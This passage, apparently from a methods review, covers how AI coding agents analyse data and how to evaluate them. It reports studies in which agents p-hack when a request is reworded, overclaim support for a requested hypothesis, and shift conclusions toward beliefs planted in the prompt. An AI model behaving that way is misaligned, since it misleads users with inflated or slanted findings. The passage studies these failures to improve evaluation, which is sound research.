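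The market data show the same mixture. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none tried relative changes from year to year, which 58% of the human teams in the original study had used. The wording of the agents' instructions might have steered them towards a trend. The choice of measure also differed between models. Every Opus agent measured market efficiency with a variance ratio, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation. When Gao and Xiao repeated the study with 35 Codex agents, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the Codex agents' volume estimates spanned 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. An evaluator who had run only Codex would have concluded that the answer hardly depends on the analysis.

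An evaluator should therefore use models from at least two companies.

Letting agents read each other's work is no substitute for that. After written reviews from other agents, 42% of the agents in the market study changed a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed them the five top-rated reports. The spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same type of measure, but they seem to have converged by copying. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

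### Beliefs in the prompt

An agent can lean towards a conclusion without being told to. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code agents (running Sonnet 4.6) opposing beliefs about four questions, including the one about immigration, and asked them all to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its final result.

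On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, about 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams with opposing views. The agents' effects still differed by 0.008 on shuffled data.

The logs show that both sides got nearly the same results in the first round. An agent with anti-immigration beliefs saw a negative association and took it as evidence. A pro-immigration agent saw almost the same numbers, suspected that differences between countries explained them, and adjusted for country. Either reaction would be reasonable on its own. The gap between the two sides' results grew with each round as the agents tried different statistical models, and it grew again when they chose which result to report.

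An AI reviewer using GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). But the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, not the 99 the agent had set aside. The human experts also agreed only weakly with each other (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a pass is not strong evidence that an analysis is sound.

Alizadeh and colleagues got a different result on the same immigration question. When they told their agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The number of supportive verdicts rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

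The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Alizadeh and colleagues used newer language models and compared one belief with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs. They also averaged the estimates from all the statistical models in each run, so their results couldn't show whether an agent would pick a favourite at the end. This last difference matters for an evaluator because users usually read only the result the agent picked.

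### Requests for a particular answer

Alizadeh and colleagues also openly asked the agents for support, telling them to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from three to five, while Claude Code's rose from two out of 20 to 18. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed. The share that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

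Their explanation is that Claude Code stopped writing down in advance what would count as support. Twelve of its plans had no such rule, compared with nine under the neutral prompt. But this can't fully explain the change, because at least six of the eight runs that did have a rule still found support, while none of the 11 runs with a rule had done so under the neutral prompt. Writing a rule into the plan is evidently not enough if the agent also decides whether the results meet it. Software should apply the rule, as it does for the evidence labels in VERITAS. Comparing each verdict with the run's own statistics would have shown that many of these 18 were overclaims.

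Whether a coding agent p-hacks, meaning it tries analyses until one gives a significant result, depends heavily on how the user words the request. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues tested two agents on four political science datasets whose published results were null or close to it. According to Balani and Panda's summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused direct requests for significant results and called them scientific misconduct, but carried out the same search when the prompt described it as a way to report uncertainty. They inflated the results most where the research design left the most choices open. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes how a researcher acting in good faith may unintentionally encourage such a search by mentioning the expected result when asking an agent to reproduce a paper.

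The newest models still often report significant results when there is no effect to find. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data with no effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88% of the time. Because the agents were free to choose what to test, these figures are not false positive rates for a stated hypothesis, but they do show that a significant p-value means little after an open-ended request.

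Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses the fact that an agent can repeat its work. They rerun it on many subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis again:

λ = how often it picks the analysis when the p-value looks favourable / how often it picks the analysis overall

corrected p-value = λ × p-value

If an agent picks an analysis in 60% of the favourable subsamples but only 20% of all subsamples, the ratio λ is 3, and multiplying a p-value of 0.02 by λ gives 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to the nominal 5%. The correction requires many extra runs and an agent whose selection behaviour is stable. Specifying the whole analysis in the prompt avoids the selection problem but prevents the agent from finding a better analysis.

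Pressure can also affect how an agent describes results it did not produce. Balani and Panda gave fixed summaries of four invented studies to a model under four instructions, and collected 30 responses for each combination. An LLM judge checked each response for changed facts and, separately, for changed tone. The table gives the share of responses that got the facts wrong.

| What the data show | Neutral | "Be honest" | Look for significance | Be brutally critical |
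|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No significant effect, small sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The tone of responses changed far more often than their facts. The critical instruction changed the tone in at least 83% of responses for every study, even where the facts stayed correct.

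The 100% is surprising because the model usually did not claim a positive effect. Instead, it presented the small study as good evidence that there was no effect, which is the common mistake of treating an underpowered result as a refutation. Balani and Panda attribute nearly all the factual errors to this combination and to criticism of a real effect, but those two account for only about two-thirds of them. Most of the rest come from criticism of the small study.

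The results need some caution because Balani and Panda don't name the model and each row rests on a single summary. The summary in the second row already stated that the effect had failed a check, which may be why no instruction changed the facts in the responses. The judge was also supposed to reserve the label "tone only" for responses whose conclusion was still right, but it gave that label to all the responses that criticised the real effect and marked 97% of them as factually wrong.

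An evaluator can test whether the prompt's wording affects the verdict by running each hypothesis with a neutral prompt, a sceptical one and one that expresses hope for a yes. The evaluator should report the exact prompts and the difference in the share of yes verdicts alongside the accuracy score.

### What to score against

The evaluator must first decide whether to fix the estimand. Fixing it prevents disputes like the one about dollars and shares, and is fairer when each hypothesis has one answer key. It doesn't remove disagreement about method, since Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand and still got opposing verdicts. Leaving it open tests whether an agent can turn a vague question into a measurable one. The key should then list the acceptable readings, so that an agent doesn't lose points for measuring shares instead of dollars.

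There are then three ways to score the result.

| Score against | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One reference analysis | Hypotheses where every sound analysis agrees | Penalises defensible alternatives |
| A set of accepted analyses | Hypotheses with a few known disputes | Someone has to decide what to accept |
| A distribution of analyses | Open questions with many possible choices | Depends on who or what generated the analyses |

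Gao and Xiao built sets of accepted analyses for ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, and another rated each as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone had seen an estimate. A third ran the combinations, and a fourth checked the code. The agents produced 1,755 estimates at a median cost of $56 per paper. For each paper, Gao and Xiao report the share of analyses whose estimate has the same sign as the published one, and the share that also reach p < 0.05.

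The analyses usually reproduced the direction of the published effect but often not its significance. For one paper, 95% of the analyses had the published sign but only 3% were also significant. For two papers, no analysis supported the published conclusion. The highest share of analyses supporting any main result was 78%. Gao and Xiao describe support as ranging from zero to unanimous, but it was unanimous only for the sign.

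The share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. If a claim holds with one measure and fails with another, a set with one analysis of each gives 50% support, but a set with five minor variations of the first and one of the second gives 83%. Low power also reduces the share. In one of the ten papers, all 216 estimates were positive and only 30% were significant, but a joint test of all of them gave p = 0.035. The blog post *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) asks what anyone should conclude from such a "glorified robustness analysis". The most useful result may be the list of choices that change the answer. In one paper, 58% of analyses supported the conclusion with the published definition of the outcome and 2% with an alternative, so a reader can focus on which definition is better.

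Miao, Pritchard and Zou use a distribution instead. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the data and keeps the analysis fixed. Their agentic bootstrap keeps the data fixed and has agents with different beliefs generate analyses, all of which go through an AI review. The m-value then measures how unusual a reported result t is among them:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

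For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed review. The middle 95% of them ranged from a strongly significant negative effect (z = −5.3) to a significant positive one (z = 2.9). If 60 of the analyses were at least as negative as a reported result, that result's m-value would be 2 × 60 / 4,392 = 0.03. Of the results human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random picks from the distribution. When the distribution was rebuilt with Codex, 93% of the results that had fallen below 0.05 did so again. The exercise cost about $100.

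A small m-value shows that a result is unusual, but an unusual result can be correct. If only one analyst spots a serious confounder, that analyst's result will get a small m-value, while a mistake that most agents share will get a large one. If every agent had adjusted for tumour grade in the VERITAS example, the correct analysis would have looked like the outlier. The analyses are also less independent than their number suggests, because they came from only about 60 runs.

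For a test set of yes-or-no verdicts, a set of accepted analyses is usually the best compromise. The evaluator can keep a single correct answer when all the analyses give the same verdict. If their verdicts differ, the correct answer is that the verdict depends on the analysis, and the agent should earn full credit only if it identifies which analytic choice causes the difference. The evaluator can publish the share of accepted analyses that support each verdict, so that readers can see which verdicts are well supported.

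### Is more analysis enough?

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* argues that analysis alone cannot settle most of these questions. An agent writing software can run the program to see whether it works, and each failure rules something out. But each new analysis of a fixed dataset adds another plausible explanation, and only a new measurement can rule explanations out. The paper concludes that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and that every claim should come with a serious attempt to refute it. Such attempts take little effort with agents, so researchers have less excuse for skipping them.

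As a demonstration, the paper describes two agents that analyzed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on a depression scale per unit of vitamin D (95% confidence interval −0.0068 to −0.0023), and the second estimated 0.0005 (−0.0050 to 0.0060). But the second interval contains the first estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to detect an effect of that size. If the possible verdicts had been "yes", "no" and "inconclusive", the agents would have answered "yes" and "inconclusive", which don't contradict each other. The effect the first agent found is also tiny, at less than a twentieth of a point for every 10 units of vitamin D.

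The best reply to the paper's argument is that existing data can refute a hypothesis if the agent has to make predictions that could fail. POPPER, which combines e-values from a series of tests, does this and also limits false positives. The paper accepts that POPPER is a step forward but objects that it only queries stored data, citing the false positive in which POPPER drew a conclusion about a gene from the wrong cell type. This objection is convincing for causal claims, because no reanalysis can remove an unmeasured confounder. It is less convincing for claims about associations in a dataset, which include most of the hypotheses in VERITAS and P-Bench.

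Even in an experiment, researchers can choose among analyses unless they fix the analysis beforehand. Of the three datasets that Bertran and colleagues used, the randomised trial had the largest gap between personas.

The proposal to pair every claim with an attempt to refute it is still worth adopting, but the critic needs testing too. In Balani and Panda's experiment, a model told to be brutally critical misjudged a real effect 97% of the time, and the critic that Stoffl and colleagues added to VERITAS stopped the team from testing hypotheses that the data could settle. An evaluator should therefore give the critic some true findings to challenge, and count an objection only if the critic supports it with an analysis that changes the result.
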